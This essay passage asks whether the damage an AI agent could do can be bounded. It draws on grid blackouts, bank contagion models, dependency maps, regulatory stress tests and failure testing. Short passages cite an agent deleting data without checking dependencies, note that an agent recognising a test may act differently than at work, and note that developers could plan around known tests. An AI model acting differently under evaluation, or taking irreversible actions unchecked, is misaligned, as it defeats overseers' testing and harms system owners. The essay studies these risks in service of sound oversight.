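Italy had also survived a similar event ten years earlier. In May 1993, according to UCTE, most of the Italian grid separated from the rest of Europe, leaving it 4,100 MW short. Automatic disconnections restored the balance, and the grid stabilized. The shortage in 2003 was about 60% larger, but UCTE saw the main difference as the severe instability that accompanied the separation. An engineer who had used the 1993 event to estimate the worst that could follow from losing the northern lines would have badly underestimated it.

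Dobson, Carreras and colleagues suggest that power grids drift toward the point at which large cascades become likely. Companies find uses for a grid's spare capacity, and after a blackout engineers strengthen the parts that failed. UCTE reports that growing cross-border trade led operators to run Europe's grid closer and closer to its limits, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation is still a conjecture about why the pattern exists.

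The models don't establish the shape of the tail either. Valdez and colleagues explain that simulations tend to produce a power law if they disconnect one overloaded line at a time and then recalculate the flows. If they disconnect all overloaded parts at once, blackouts tend to be either small or very large, with few in between. This seemingly minor choice can therefore change the estimated risk of a disaster. The only firm upper limit on a blackout's size is the whole grid, which is too high to help decide what an agent should be allowed to do.

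### A bound for contagion between banks

Banking offers a better example of a useful bound. Banks lend to one another, so a bank that cannot repay its debts may leave its lenders unable to repay theirs. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), Eisenberg and Noe worked out how much each bank would pay. Their clearing rule is

payment = the smaller of (what the bank owes) and (its outside assets + what other banks pay it).

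If a bank can't pay in full, its creditors share what it has in proportion to what it owes them. Each bank's payment depends on the others' payments, so the rule has to hold for all the banks at once. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

Suppose bank A owes B £100 million, and B owes C £80 million. A's assets are worth only £60 million, so it pays B £40 million less than it owes. B has £10 million of other assets, so it can pay C £70 million. C loses only £10 million because B's capital absorbed the other £30 million of A's shortfall. If C has more than £10 million of capital, the contagion stops there.

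*How likely is contagion in financial networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2015) uses this absorption to calculate an upper limit on the damage without data on who lent to whom. The limit depends on the first failed bank's assets outside the banking system, its capital, and the share of its debts that it owes to other banks.

A hypothetical bank has £500 billion of outside assets and £25 billion of capital, and it owes 20% of its debts to other banks. Even if its outside assets became worthless, its creditors would lose at most £475 billion, and other banks would bear £95 billion of that. The losses could pass from bank to bank, but the total capital they destroyed could not exceed £95 billion. Unpaid loans alone therefore could not bankrupt any group of banks with more than £95 billion of capital between them.

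Glasserman and Young found that widespread contagion is relatively difficult to produce through unpaid loans alone. A group of banks is often more likely to fail because each suffers its own losses than because one bank's failure spreads to the rest. The risk of contagion is greatest when banks differ greatly in size and the first to fail has little capital and owes a lot to other banks.

The bound holds only if no bank passes on more than it loses. Glasserman and Young point out that this condition can fail in practice, because bankruptcy itself costs money and a loss of confidence can lower the value of a bank's debts before it misses any payment. Forced sales can also harm sellers that have not lent to one another, as happened among the LDI funds in 2022.

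Software usually has nothing like a bank's capital to absorb part of an error. The pump wholesaler's billing service, for example, passed on the whole mistake. Components can also magnify the errors they receive, as Knight's router did. To bound an agent's damage as Glasserman and Young bounded a bank's, an engineer would have to show that no component can magnify an error.

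## Can a map of dependencies bound the risk?

Glasserman and Young could bound the losses from contagion between banks without knowing who had lent to whom. No such method exists for software, so an engineer who wants to bound the losses an AI agent could cause has to find out what depends on what. With a dependency map, the engineer can follow the arrows from everything the agent can change and add up the possible losses. For the pump wholesaler, the arrows lead from the order table to billing, then to a payment capped at 10,000 euros.

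That sum is a real upper limit only if four premises hold:

1. The map is complete, so it includes every dependency through which harm could spread.
2. The map is current.
3. The map gives the strength of each dependency, meaning how much of a failure passes through it and how quickly.
4. Whoever is about to act consults the map. This matters when the limit relies on the agent to avoid dangerous actions.

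A nearly correct map can still give a badly wrong limit on the risk. In the two-network model, the planner's forecast failed because it left out one dependence.

### What each way of making a map leaves out

Engineers can map dependencies by collecting declarations, such as configuration files that list what a program needs, by recording which programs contact one another, or by surveying the people who run each system.

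Declarations contain only what somebody thought to write down. Even an accurate one can mislead, as the Terraform state file did at DataTalks.Club.

Tracing doesn't rely on anyone's memory, which matters when a system is too large for any one person to know. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) describes the software behind Facebook and Instagram. In December 2022 it consisted of 18,500 services (separate programs that each do a particular job), running as more than 12 million copies. Logs recorded 393,622 links between services that had communicated.

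Meta tracks a request by attaching an identifier to it, and each service that handles the request adds a record. Engineers then join the records into a trace. Meta traces only a sample of requests, and in one group of advertising requests it traced at most about one in 10,000. A trace also breaks off if a service limits its recording, loses a record or has no tracing code, and Huye and colleagues could not recover most of the broken paths. Long paths broke most often. Among requests that ranked items such as posts in a feed, 80% of the paths that reached a third level of services ended there without a full record. Few of these requests went that deep, so most of the traces were unaffected, but a cascade can follow the long paths that tracing records worst.

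A map that lacks only a few dependencies can still be missing steps from many long paths. If it contains 95% of all dependencies and the missing ones are scattered at random, the chance that it contains every step of a five-step path is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of such paths have a gap, and an engineer tracing one of them would stop at the gap and leave the damage beyond it out of the risk estimate.

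Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) later examined traces published by the Chinese company Alibaba. DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, reports that only 58.32% of the 2021 traces were free of inconsistencies, and that a repair program raised the usable share to 83.82%. For the 2022 traces, the figures were 86.42% before repair and 98.6% after. Records can therefore improve a lot within a year, but anyone who relied on the 2021 traces without checking them would have had a poor map of dependencies and no obvious sign that it was poor.

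Some dependencies produce no traffic to trace, as when the LDI funds harmed one another without exchanging a message. Others produce traffic that doesn't look like a dependency. The wholesaler's billing service reads the order table in its own hourly job, so a trace of the agent's edit would end at the table.

Rare dependencies are also easy to miss. Meta kept its traces for 30 days, so a link a company uses only for its annual accounts would usually be absent from such records. Even everyday requests vary. Huye and colleagues found that a service that called others did so in an average of 12 to 28 different combinations, depending on the group of requests. An hour of monitoring would miss many of the less common combinations.

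Recovery paths may be the largest gap in a dependency map, because nothing uses them on a normal day. Amazon's support site ran into invalid account data only after it switched regions, and Italy's national control center lost its data links three hours into the 2003 blackout. Tracing would have found these dependencies only during the emergency.

A survey can uncover facts that don't appear in any message, such as the voltage at which a relay disconnects a power plant. But people can report only what they know, and even the official investigators of the Iberian blackout received incomplete data. Common causes are hard to find with any of the three methods. An engineer can add a shared power supply or cloud region to the map as a component, with arrows to everything that needs it, but would find it much harder to show a period of a few weeks when every bank is rushing to install patches.

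### Europe's register of technology providers

The European Union now surveys its whole financial sector for one kind of dependency, contracts for information technology services. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must keep a register of all these contracts (Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*). National authorities collected the registers in April and May 2025 (Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*). In November, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used them to name 19 critical providers, which are now under EU oversight (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)).

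A bank knows which cloud provider it uses but can't see how many other banks use the same one, so no single firm could have drawn up the list. The register is useful to supervisors because it turns one important common cause into a declared dependency.

The register is much less useful for bounding a loss, because it records contracts rather than how the technology works. A bank in Frankfurt could have correctly registered its contract with Amazon and still not known that its Redshift logins depended on systems in Virginia. The register is also a snapshot. Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* gives its reference date as 31 December of the previous year, so a contract signed in January is missing for more than a year. The quality of the entries is uncertain too. In February 2026 the European Banking Authority added another check of their content and warned that firms might have to resubmit them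 in April.

Listing a provider does not give supervisors full control over it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' power over cloud companies could be limited even though the DORA list includes some providers' EU subsidiaries.

Failures involving third parties caused almost a third of the major technology incidents that firms reported in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. That share also includes failures involving other financial firms, infrastructure providers and technology companies within the same group. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that reporting practices differed across the EU, so the share is approximate. But if it is roughly right, most major incidents did not come from the outside suppliers that the register covers.

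### Estimating how many dependencies are missing

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Engineers can use the same method to estimate how many dependencies nobody has found.

Suppose two teams search a system independently. One finds 80 dependencies, the other finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 80. If it also found half of all the dependencies, its 60 must be half of the total:

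total = 80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120.

Together, the teams have found 100 different dependencies (80 + 60 − 40), which leaves about 20 unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate rough, and the number unseen could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 35.

The method assumes that a dependency the first team missed is no harder for the second team to find than any other. The table shows what can happen when this assumption is false.

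| Situation | First team | Second team | On both lists | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 more dependencies, used only in recovery, that neither team can see | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| 120 dependencies, but the second team uses the first team's sources | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In the second row, both teams worked from traces of normal traffic. Their results are identical to those in the first row, so no analysis of the lists could reveal the other 50. In the third row, the second team found only what the first had found, and the estimate suggests that the map is complete. Greater similarity between two searches tends to make the map look more complete.

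Meta's broken traces would cause this problem, because two teams that relied on them would both tend to miss the deepest calls. One team should therefore work from traces while the other reads the code or interviews operators. If the two methods find mostly different dependencies, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm the missing dependencies could do. One unseen link to a login service matters more than twenty to an internal lunch menu. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking for dependencies, but the map may still be incomplete when the estimate is low, which is only weak evidence that the mapping is finished.

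### How quickly a map goes out of date

Meta introduced 180,000 new service names in 22 months and later retired 89.7% of them. These figures overstate how unstable its software was, because one platform for running machine-learning models gave each customer's model its own service name. On an average day, that platform accounted for 60% of all services. Huye and colleagues excluded it and a similar special case, and found that 40% of the remaining services lasted the whole 22 months and only 7.7% disappeared within a week.

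The other services still appeared or disappeared during a period of less than two years. Dependencies may also change faster than service names, since a programmer can add a dependency by editing one line in a service that keeps its name for years. Each team at Meta controls its own services, and nobody coordinates the overall structure.

Continuous tracing keeps a map up to date, but engineers have to decide when to remove an inactive link. If they delete links after 30 days without traffic, the map loses those used only for the annual accounts. Keeping every link fills the map with links to retired services, and people stop trusting it.

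A map can also go out of date within minutes, as the grid calculations did when operators responded to the oscillations before the Iberian blackout. An agent makes its own map outdated when it changes infrastructure, because it read the map at the start of its task, before the change.

### Small errors about strength

In 2016, the economists Stefano Battiston and Joseph Stiglitz and three colleagues studied how mistakes about individual contracts affect estimates of the risk that a whole group of banks will fail. *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (Battiston 2020) presents a simple version of the problem with three banks.

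Here is their model with invented numbers. Each bank has £1 billion of capital and £10 billion of outside investments, whose value can change by −12.5% to +12.5%, with every change in that range equally likely. A bank that has lent nothing to other banks fails if its investments lose more than 10%, which has a probability of 10%.

Now suppose a bank has also lent £1 billion to another bank, which fails and repays only 60%. The lender loses £400 million on the loan, so a 6% fall in its investments is enough to bankrupt it. The probability of such a fall is 26%. If the borrower repays only 50%, a 5% fall is enough, and the probability is 30%.

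The banks can be connected in three ways. In a star, one bank has lent to the other two. In a chain, the first has lent to the second and the second to the third. In a ring, the third has also lent to the first. The table gives the probability that all three fail.

| Connection | Borrowers repay 60% | Borrowers repay 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (10% × 10% × lender's risk) | 0.26% | 0.30% | 15% |
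| Chain (10% × lender's risk²) | 0.68% | 0.90% | 33% |
| Ring (lender's risk³) | 1.76% | 2.70% | 54% |

An analyst who knew exactly who lent to whom, but slightly overestimated how much failed banks repay, would underestimate the danger in all three cases. The underestimate is worst in the ring because the repayment error enters the calculation three times. Battiston argues more generally that errors multiply along chains of connected banks, so a more complex network can be both riskier and harder to assess.

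In a ring, even perfect data may not determine which banks fail. If all three banks lose 7% on their investments, each survives if its borrower pays and fails if its borrower fails, so the data are consistent with all three surviving or all three failing. The table counts such cases as failures. Stiglitz (2017), in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, lists this uncertainty as a general feature of connected banks. He also argues that gaps in the map can encourage risk. If lenders can't see a bank's links, they charge it the average rate for similar banks, so it can add risky links without paying more. He suggests that regulators may do better to control the structure of the network, for example by routing trades through a well-funded clearing house, because structure is easier to observe than behavior.

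Regulators often know only how much each bank has lent and borrowed in total, and have to guess the individual loans. Suppose banks A and B have each lent £60 million, and C and D have each borrowed £60 million. One guess that fits these totals is that A and B each lent £30 million to C and £30 million to D. Another is that A lent everything to C and B lent everything to D. If C repays nothing and each lender has £40 million of capital, both lenders survive under the first guess, but A fails under the second.

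Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, tested seven methods of making such guesses on 25 financial networks from 13 jurisdictions. Researchers in each jurisdiction knew the true links, ran the same code on their confidential data, and shared only the scores. Among the methods that produce a single map, the one that used as few links as possible was usually best at predicting which links existed. Methods that spread the amounts more evenly were better at predicting the size of each link. They also did best at ranking banks by how much damage their failure would cause, which suggests that the ranking depends more on the size of the loans than on the exact pattern of links.

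Scores for predicting links can mislead when links are rare. In the Italian interbank network, only about 1% of the possible links existed, so a blank map would have been right for roughly 99% of the pairs while missing every loan. The method that predicted the fewest links scored well largely because it predicted few false ones, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss more real ones. For an engineer trying to limit an agent's damage, a missed link is usually worse than a false one, which only leads to too much caution.

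### The best case for mapping

Power engineers have shown that a good map can be useful. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated cascades on the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 snapshots of the grid from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. In each simulation they removed three lines, then repeatedly recalculated the flow of power and disconnected an overheated line until no more lines failed. They checked the simulated cascade sizes against records of real outages.

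Only 10.8% of the grid's lines ever failed from within a cascade, mostly through overload, and 2.16% of all lines accounted for about 85% of those failures. Many more lines went dead only because the lines supplying them had failed. In Texas, an average of 48 out of 7,637 lines were vulnerable in any one snapshot. Large blackouts also tended to start closer to the vulnerable lines than small blackouts did.

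A grid company could therefore concentrate on a small part of its network. It could also require an agent to get approval before switching anything near the vulnerable lines, which would be much more practical than requiring approval everywhere.

Still, this identifies priorities without setting an upper limit on the risk. About 15% of the overload failures happened outside the worst 2.16% of links. The vulnerable lines overlapped between snapshots, but few were vulnerable in all of them, and average cascade size varied by a factor of ten to a hundred with the season, year and demand. Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening the vulnerable lines could create new weak ones elsewhere. Their simplified power-flow calculation also leaves out the voltage problems that caused the Iberian blackout.

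Most companies would struggle to repeat the study on their software. Grid operators file detailed data with a federal regulator, and the laws of physics determine how power shifts when a line fails. But a program that loses a service it needs may wait, crash, retry or carry on with old data, depending on what its programmer wrote. Even for the grid, Yang and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the data, which an agent working for one of the grid's customers would not normally have.

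### AI agents as readers and makers of maps

Even an excellent map doesn't help if an agent acts without checking, as the one at PocketOS did. A company can build the map into its tools so that a delete command first lists everything the map shows as depending on the target, whether or not the agent thinks to check. This fixes the fourth premise but not the first three, because the command can't list dependencies that are missing from the map.

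Agents might be more valuable for making the map. An agent could read the code and documentation of every service in a company, compare them with the traces, and repeat this each night. This should help most with dependencies that someone has already written down in an unlikely place, such as the one described in a warning near the bottom of Railway's backups page. An agent with access to Redshift's code might also have noticed that logins everywhere went through Virginia, but Redshift's customers could not have given their own agents that access.

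Two agents built on the same model and reading the same files are also likely to miss the same dependencies (third row of the table of searches). Their close agreement would then look like evidence that the map is complete.

Using agents also adds dependencies to map. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) recommends dependency mapping for infrastructure that uses AI, but notes that failures may spread through shared models, data and automated processes that a map of physical connections would not show. Employees may also use AI tools that their company has neither approved nor recorded. A map would need to include each agent, the model it runs on and the credentials it can access.

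The measurements closest to this task are mixed. The program that repaired Alibaba's traces shows that software can fill many gaps, though it worked only on calls that had left some record. A map for bounding harm would also need a judgment about what each link can do. The disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility labels suggest that such judgments are unreliable even with AI help.

A company could test how well an agent maps dependencies by adding 20 known ones, including some used only in recovery, to a copy of its systems and counting how many the agent finds. The count would give a reasonable estimate of how well the agent detects dependencies of those kinds. The company would also need to count false links, since an agent could find all 20 by linking every component to every other.

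## Can stress testing bound the risk?

A dependency map shows only the connections that somebody has recorded. A stress test can reveal others, because an engineer who switches off a service sees what stops working. Engineers and regulators can safely try a ruinous shock on a model, such as a calculation or a questionnaire, but the result will miss whatever the model leaves out. A test on a live system includes the real dependencies, but the owner can only try shocks that the system will probably survive.

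### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac always passed

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned, or guaranteed against default, about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set how much capital they needed. By then, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, had concluded that a company meeting the test's standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than required in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

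The test ran each company's loans through ten years of bad conditions. A statistical model estimated how many borrowers would default, using facts such as the loan's age and its size relative to the value of the house. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

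Frame and colleagues found that OFHEO's model was badly out of date. OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. To separate this problem from the choice of scenario, they gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but the actual figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Borrowers' behavior had changed. In the older data, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely. Refitting the model every quarter, with data available at the time, would have roughly halved the errors after 2006.

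The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11%, but they fell by 18%. In its scenario, prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With the original model and scenario, the capital needed for these mortgages first exceeded the legal minimum in the third quarter of 2008, the quarter in which the companies failed. With a refitted model, extra data such as local unemployment, and the actual fall in prices, it would have exceeded the minimum two years earlier.

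The test would still have had a third fault, because it covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved version therefore implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave future loans out because any assumption about them would be speculative. A company that tests an AI agent on its current systems has the same difficulty, because it would have to guess what its programmers will connect later.

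OFHEO had reasons not to update the model. By law, anyone with the data had to be able to reproduce the test, so the regulator published every equation, and each change required a new round of public rule-making. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the companies had powerful friends there. Publishing the whole test let the companies plan around it and take risks that the model did not capture well. Developers who know exactly which tests their agent must pass could plan around them in a similar way.

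Frame and colleagues do not fault OFHEO for failing to predict the crash. The national fall in house prices was larger than any previously recorded, and a test scenario severe enough to ensure that the companies never failed might have cost more than it saved. Passing the test supported only the claim that the companies would survive one scenario under one model, which is much weaker than the claim that their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

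### What firms expected of one another

OFHEO tested each company alone. After the 2022 crisis, in which pension funds' forced sales lowered the value of one another's bonds, the Bank of England wanted to see how firms' reactions combine. In its system-wide exercise, the Bank (2024) asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and clearing houses what they would do during two weeks of market turmoil set off by a geopolitical crisis. It compared their answers and then ran a later round with worsening market conditions, so that firms could respond to the effects of one another's decisions.

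The most useful results were the contradictions between the fund managers' answers and the banks'. More than half of the fund managers thought they could meet at least some urgent needs with extra repo (borrowing secured on bonds), which LDI funds had also used. The banks' answers suggest that over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Most banks had the money but did not want to lend more to clients who might fail. A fund manager could have tested its own plan repeatedly without discovering this, because its mistake was about what the banks would decide.

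Firms also misjudged how much extra collateral clearing houses would demand. Members' median estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Many members had assumed the same percentage increase as in earlier crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises and so reacted less to a similar shock. The members erred on the safe side this time, but the Bank warns that relying on past crises could produce an underestimate in another scenario.

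In the exercise, the market for British government bonds (gilts) kept working but had little spare capacity. Funds and pension schemes sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. These sales used up 70% of what banks would buy before demanding better terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-term gilts would have used up the rest.

The corporate bond market did worse. LDI funds now keep larger reserves because of the 2022 gilt crisis, and they quickly asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to refill them. This safeguard for the gilt market put pressure on corporate bonds, because some schemes raised the money by selling them or withdrawing from funds that held them. Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of the safer sterling corporate bonds, so prices would have had to fall rapidly to attract other buyers.

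The results were also soon out of date. On the exercise's starting date, 31 October 2023, hedge funds were lending more cash through gilt repo than they borrowed, and they gained when yields rose. By the time the Bank of England published its report 13 months later, they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and exhaust what banks were willing to buy.

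The Bank does not present the outcome as a forecast, and notes that bankers might be more cautious in a real crisis than they were in the exercise. The results are strong evidence that there were undeclared dependencies between firms and that some margins were narrow, but they do not put an upper limit on losses.

### Where AI-specific tests stand

In January 2026, British MPs called for stress tests built around AI. Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had told them that an AI stress test of the market would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that such tests are useful but did not promise a separate one. Instead, the Bank would study AI scenarios for use in its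 broader stress tests and add them to tests of cybersecurity and operations.

The operational part is now the most definite. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of how firms withstand and recover from disruption will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models). The authorities planned a smaller exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their response to several such incidents at once. In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

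A market-wide exercise on trading agents is further off. The Bank of England's successor to its 2024 exercise covers private markets and is due to finish in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which is a different danger from agents all selling at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the following exercise, but nobody had decided. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos, which places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

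There is still some time to develop these tests. In a survey published in October, only 2% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents with broad autonomy, while 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and 46% used agents that can act within set restrictions.

Agents could make one part of the 2024 exercise more reliable. The Bank had to ask managers what they would do, but a firm can run its trading agent through the scenario and record how the agent responds. This record would be better evidence than a manager's prediction, provided the firm still uses the same agent when a crisis comes and the agent acts the same way with real money.

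### Switching off live services

Google found a simple way to expose undeclared dependencies. Chubby is an internal service that helps programs on many machines coordinate, for example by agreeing which of them is in charge. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers, the worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services on it as if it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that Google's users noticed.

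Chubby's engineers had set an availability target below 100%. If real failures don't use up the permitted downtime in a quarter, the engineers now take Chubby down deliberately. With a target of 99.95%, for example, they could switch it off for up to about 65 minutes a quarter. A team that has carelessly come to rely on Chubby then discovers the dependency within months, during an outage that engineers can end.

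A stress test that takes a service offline can find dependencies that tracing misses, and it doesn't require a map of them. But it shows only the effects that appear before the service comes back. At Amazon, a ten-minute test outage of DynamoDB might have caused too few of EC2's leases to expire to reveal that the program renewing them could collapse.

Netflix engineers deal with failures routinely because the company's program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. In larger exercises, Netflix moves its traffic out of an entire Amazon region. In September 2015, a DynamoDB failure in Northern Virginia disrupted more than 20 other Amazon services. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) reports that the company's own service dipped only briefly and attributes this to the exercises.

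Facebook ran similar drills, taking data centers and whole regions offline. On 4 October 2021, an engineer's command to check the capacity of the network between its data centers disconnected all of them. A tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours. In *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, writes that the drills helped engineers restart everything without further failures, although no drill had simulated losing the whole network.

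Both companies judged their own programs, and neither could compare its results with those of an identical company that had run no drills. Still, the two cases are consistent. Netflix coped with a failure it had practiced, while Facebook's practice helped with the restart but had not covered the failure that made the restart necessary.

### Bugs that a simple test would catch

Tests simpler than a regional drill can expose many serious software failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost service.

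In 92% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the software first detected a manageable error and then handled it wrongly. Some of the error-handling code was empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. They judged that simple tests of this code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic cases. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures, so expensive replicas were rarely necessary.

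This is the best evidence that testing is worth doing, and AI agents that write code could produce such tests easily. It does not bound the risk, because these tests would have missed 42% of the catastrophic failures. The sample also includes only faults that developers had already diagnosed, each within a single software system. Running each piece of error-handling code once would probably not have revealed Amazon's race condition, which depended on timing.

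### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without causing damage. If every task has the same probability *p* of damage and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Any higher damage rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20.

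| Tasks without damage | 95% upper limit per task | Damaging tasks per million at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A score of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. If Claude Code's zero in the tests by Qu and colleagues had come from 100 independent scenarios, the true rate could still be 3%.

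*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied this kind of reasoning to software that must almost never fail, such as critical flight controls on airliners, which had a target of no more than one failure in a billion hours. If testing is the only evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running equally long again. Testers would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years on one machine, to give the program an even chance of running another billion.

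The 3/n limit also requires trials that represent the agent's real work. Suppose 5% of an agent's real tasks involve recovering from an outage, and the tests include none of these. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit for the other 95% of tasks is 0.1%, but the agent might cause damage in every recovery task. The limit for all its work is then about 5.1%, and more tests of the other tasks could never bring it below 5%. An agent that can recognize a test may also be more or less careful during it than at work. It may also mistake the real world for a test, as happened in Anthropic's security exercises.

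Repeating a test can add less evidence than running a new, independent one. A developer might run 100 scenarios 30 times each and report 3,000 trials without damage. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent causes damage, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of damage is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repaired program is strictly a new program, since the repair may have introduced another fault, so the cautious course is to restart the count. An agent changes whenever its owner replaces the model or edits its instructions, tools or permissions. It can also change through its memory, and the infrastructure around it changes too. If a company runs 1,000 tests a week and something important changes every week, its upper limit on the failure rate never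 falls below 0.3%, however many years it keeps testing.

An engineer can reasonably argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence intact. The limit on risk then depends on that judgment as well as on the test count. OFHEO made a similar judgment by default when it applied a model based on pre-1998 loans to loans made ten years later.

Even when all the conditions hold, 3/n bounds how often damage occurs, but not how severe it is. One damaging task in 1,000 might mean a misplaced file or the loss of a company's only customer database.

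### Too many combinations

Testing every way a system can fail would avoid the uncertainty of sampling, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Testing only small combinations seems more feasible, because 90% of the failures Yuan and colleagues studied needed no more than three events, such as a machine stopping or a user sending a request. Even so, a system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

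| Components that fail together | Combinations | Time needed at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 499,500 | 347 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 316 years |

The N-1 rule for power grids covers only the first row of the table, the failure of a single component. The table also understates the number of cases to test, because it counts each combination once. Three components can fail in six different orders, and a pair of failures that is harmless at night may be disastrous at peak demand.

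An engineer could test a random sample of pairs instead. If 3,000 pairs chosen at random cause no serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of dangerous pairs is 0.1%, which still allows for up to about 500 dangerous pairs among the 499,500. Real failures also don't occur in random pairs. Two servers that share a power supply are much more likely to fail together than two in different countries, and one mistaken command from an agent can disable every system its credentials give it access to.

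*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016) describes a more selective search that Netflix tried with Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues. Their program starts from a trace of a successful request and works out which failures could have prevented it from succeeding. If a backup could have done the same job as the main service, the program tests the loss of both together. It skips combinations that could not have mattered. For the request that starts the Netflix app, about 200 experiments found 11 serious weaknesses. This is far more practical than testing every combination of services, but the program can skip a combination that matters because of a link no trace recorded.

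### What nobody can rehearse

Google can switch Chubby back on, and Netflix can return its traffic to a region, but a company can't safely delete the only copy of its data to find out whether it would survive the loss. If it wouldn't, the test would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test to see whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. Tests on a live system also can't practically establish a 3/n limit for such outcomes, because that would take thousands of trials, any one of which might be ruinous.

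Engineers can sometimes rehearse an irreversible action on disposable resources. PocketOS could have created a storage volume with dummy data, backed it up, deleted it through Railway's API and tried to restore it. This would have shown within minutes that the visible backups disappeared with the volume, but only if someone had thought to test deletion through the API.

The other option is to test on a replica, which an agent can break without doing harm. But a replica may differ from the live system in a way that affects the result, as Microsoft's weaker test machines did before its November 2026 outage. A fresh replica of Knight Capital's router would have had the new code on all eight servers, including the one the technician missed, so the flagged orders would have worked correctly.

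Replicas also leave out how people outside the system would respond. A copy of the pump wholesaler's three services would show a false order for 400 pumps turning into a payment, but not whether the supplier would return the money. People who simulate a market have to assume how much other investors will buy when prices fall.

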